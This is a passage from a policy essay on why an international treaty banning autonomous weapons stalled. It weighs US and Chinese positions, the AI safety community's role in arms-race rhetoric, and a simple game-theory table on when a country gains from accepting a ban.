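Trust gets a low grade despite some evidence that Beijing was listening. A few days after Hicks announced Replicator, Chinese state television broadcast a segment called "Pentagon Launches 'Replicator' Plan Against China", which included a hologram of her. Hicks and Sherman had expected Beijing to pay attention, and had worked with intelligence experts on wording that would suit American aims towards the Chinese military. A message designed to deter naturally sounds threatening, so the programme could well have made China more suspicious. But China abstained on the UN resolution two months later and again in 2026, and those votes give no sign that its policy changed.

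### What AI safety advocates added

The AI safety community's best-known arguments for an American lead came too late to have caused most of this. Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024, and Amodei proposed his coalition of democracies that October. By then the United States had resisted a treaty in 2018 and 2021, and Hicks had launched Replicator. She and Sherman credit the idea for Replicator to defence officials, who worried about procurement and the Chinese military, not about losing control of AI.

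Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" came early enough to matter, but it counts against the AI safety community only if the head of OpenAI belongs to that community. Either way, Facebook, Scale AI and Eric Schmidt's commission soon gave similar warnings with little or no reference to safety. Even if everyone in AI safety had kept quiet about China, officials would still have heard about the race from people with more influence in the Pentagon.

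AI safety advocates may have had more effect on engineers. A company that sells weapons has an obvious reason to warn about China, so someone who fears AI but still thinks democracies must lead in it is more likely to persuade a programmer who dislikes military work. Demis Hassabis, the clearest example of an expert whose position shifted, signed the 2015 letter, and ten years later he cited the need for democracies to lead when Google dropped its pledge on weapons. But Google also had commercial reasons, and a company can drop its own pledge without opposing a treaty.

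Other people in AI safety opposed autonomous weapons throughout this period. The Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries Including the US and Russia Hamper Discussions* (2018) publicised campaigners' frustration with the CCW, and Tegmark was in the news for the same complaint in 2026. That year, nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to refuse to let AI kill people without human oversight. Even Anthropic, which argues for an American lead, gave up its Pentagon business rather than supply AI for fully autonomous weapons. The AI safety community probably had little overall effect on the treaty, and it isn't clear whether that effect helped or hurt.

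### When fear of a race helps the case for a treaty

The 2015 letter's main argument for a ban was the danger of an arms race. Campaigners made the same argument at the UN two years later, warning that a race was already under way, according to The Guardian's *'Robots are not taking over,' says head of UN body* (2017). Amandeep Gill, the diplomat who chaired the UN talks, asked people not to dramatise the issue.

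A small change to Katzke and Futerman's example shows how the same word can support opposite policies. Suppose two countries get 10 each if both accept a ban, and a country that accepts it alone gets 0. Let w be what a country gets if it alone has the weapons, and r what each gets if both have them. If a country thinks there is a probability p that its rival will comply, it should accept the ban when

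The inequality 10p > wp + r(1 − p) simplifies to p > r/(10 − w + r) as long as w is less than 10 + r.

| What the country believes | w | r | How likely the rival's compliance must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the weapons alone brings little | 2 | 1 | More than 11% |
| Having them alone brings a lot | 9 | 1 | More than 50% |
| Having them alone brings a lot, but a race is terrible for both | 9 | 0.1 | More than 9% |
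| Winning is better than a ban | 11 | 1 | No probability is high enough |

People who say the United States must win are telling officials that w is high. The letter's signatories argued that r is low, because cheap weapons would spread to everyone, including terrorists. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which gives the great powers another reason to think r is low. A government could accept both that w is high and that r is low, as in the third row, and still find a ban attractive.

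The warning persuades some countries more easily than others. Austria and Panama have no prospect of winning a race in autonomous weapons, so they lose little by banning them, while the United States and Russia can imagine winning, at least for a while. This fits the past eleven years, in which more governments have come to want a treaty but the most heavily armed ones have not been convinced. The argument has also become harder to make since 2015, when people could still hope to prevent a race. A government that believes one has already started may decide that it has to arm first and negotiate later.
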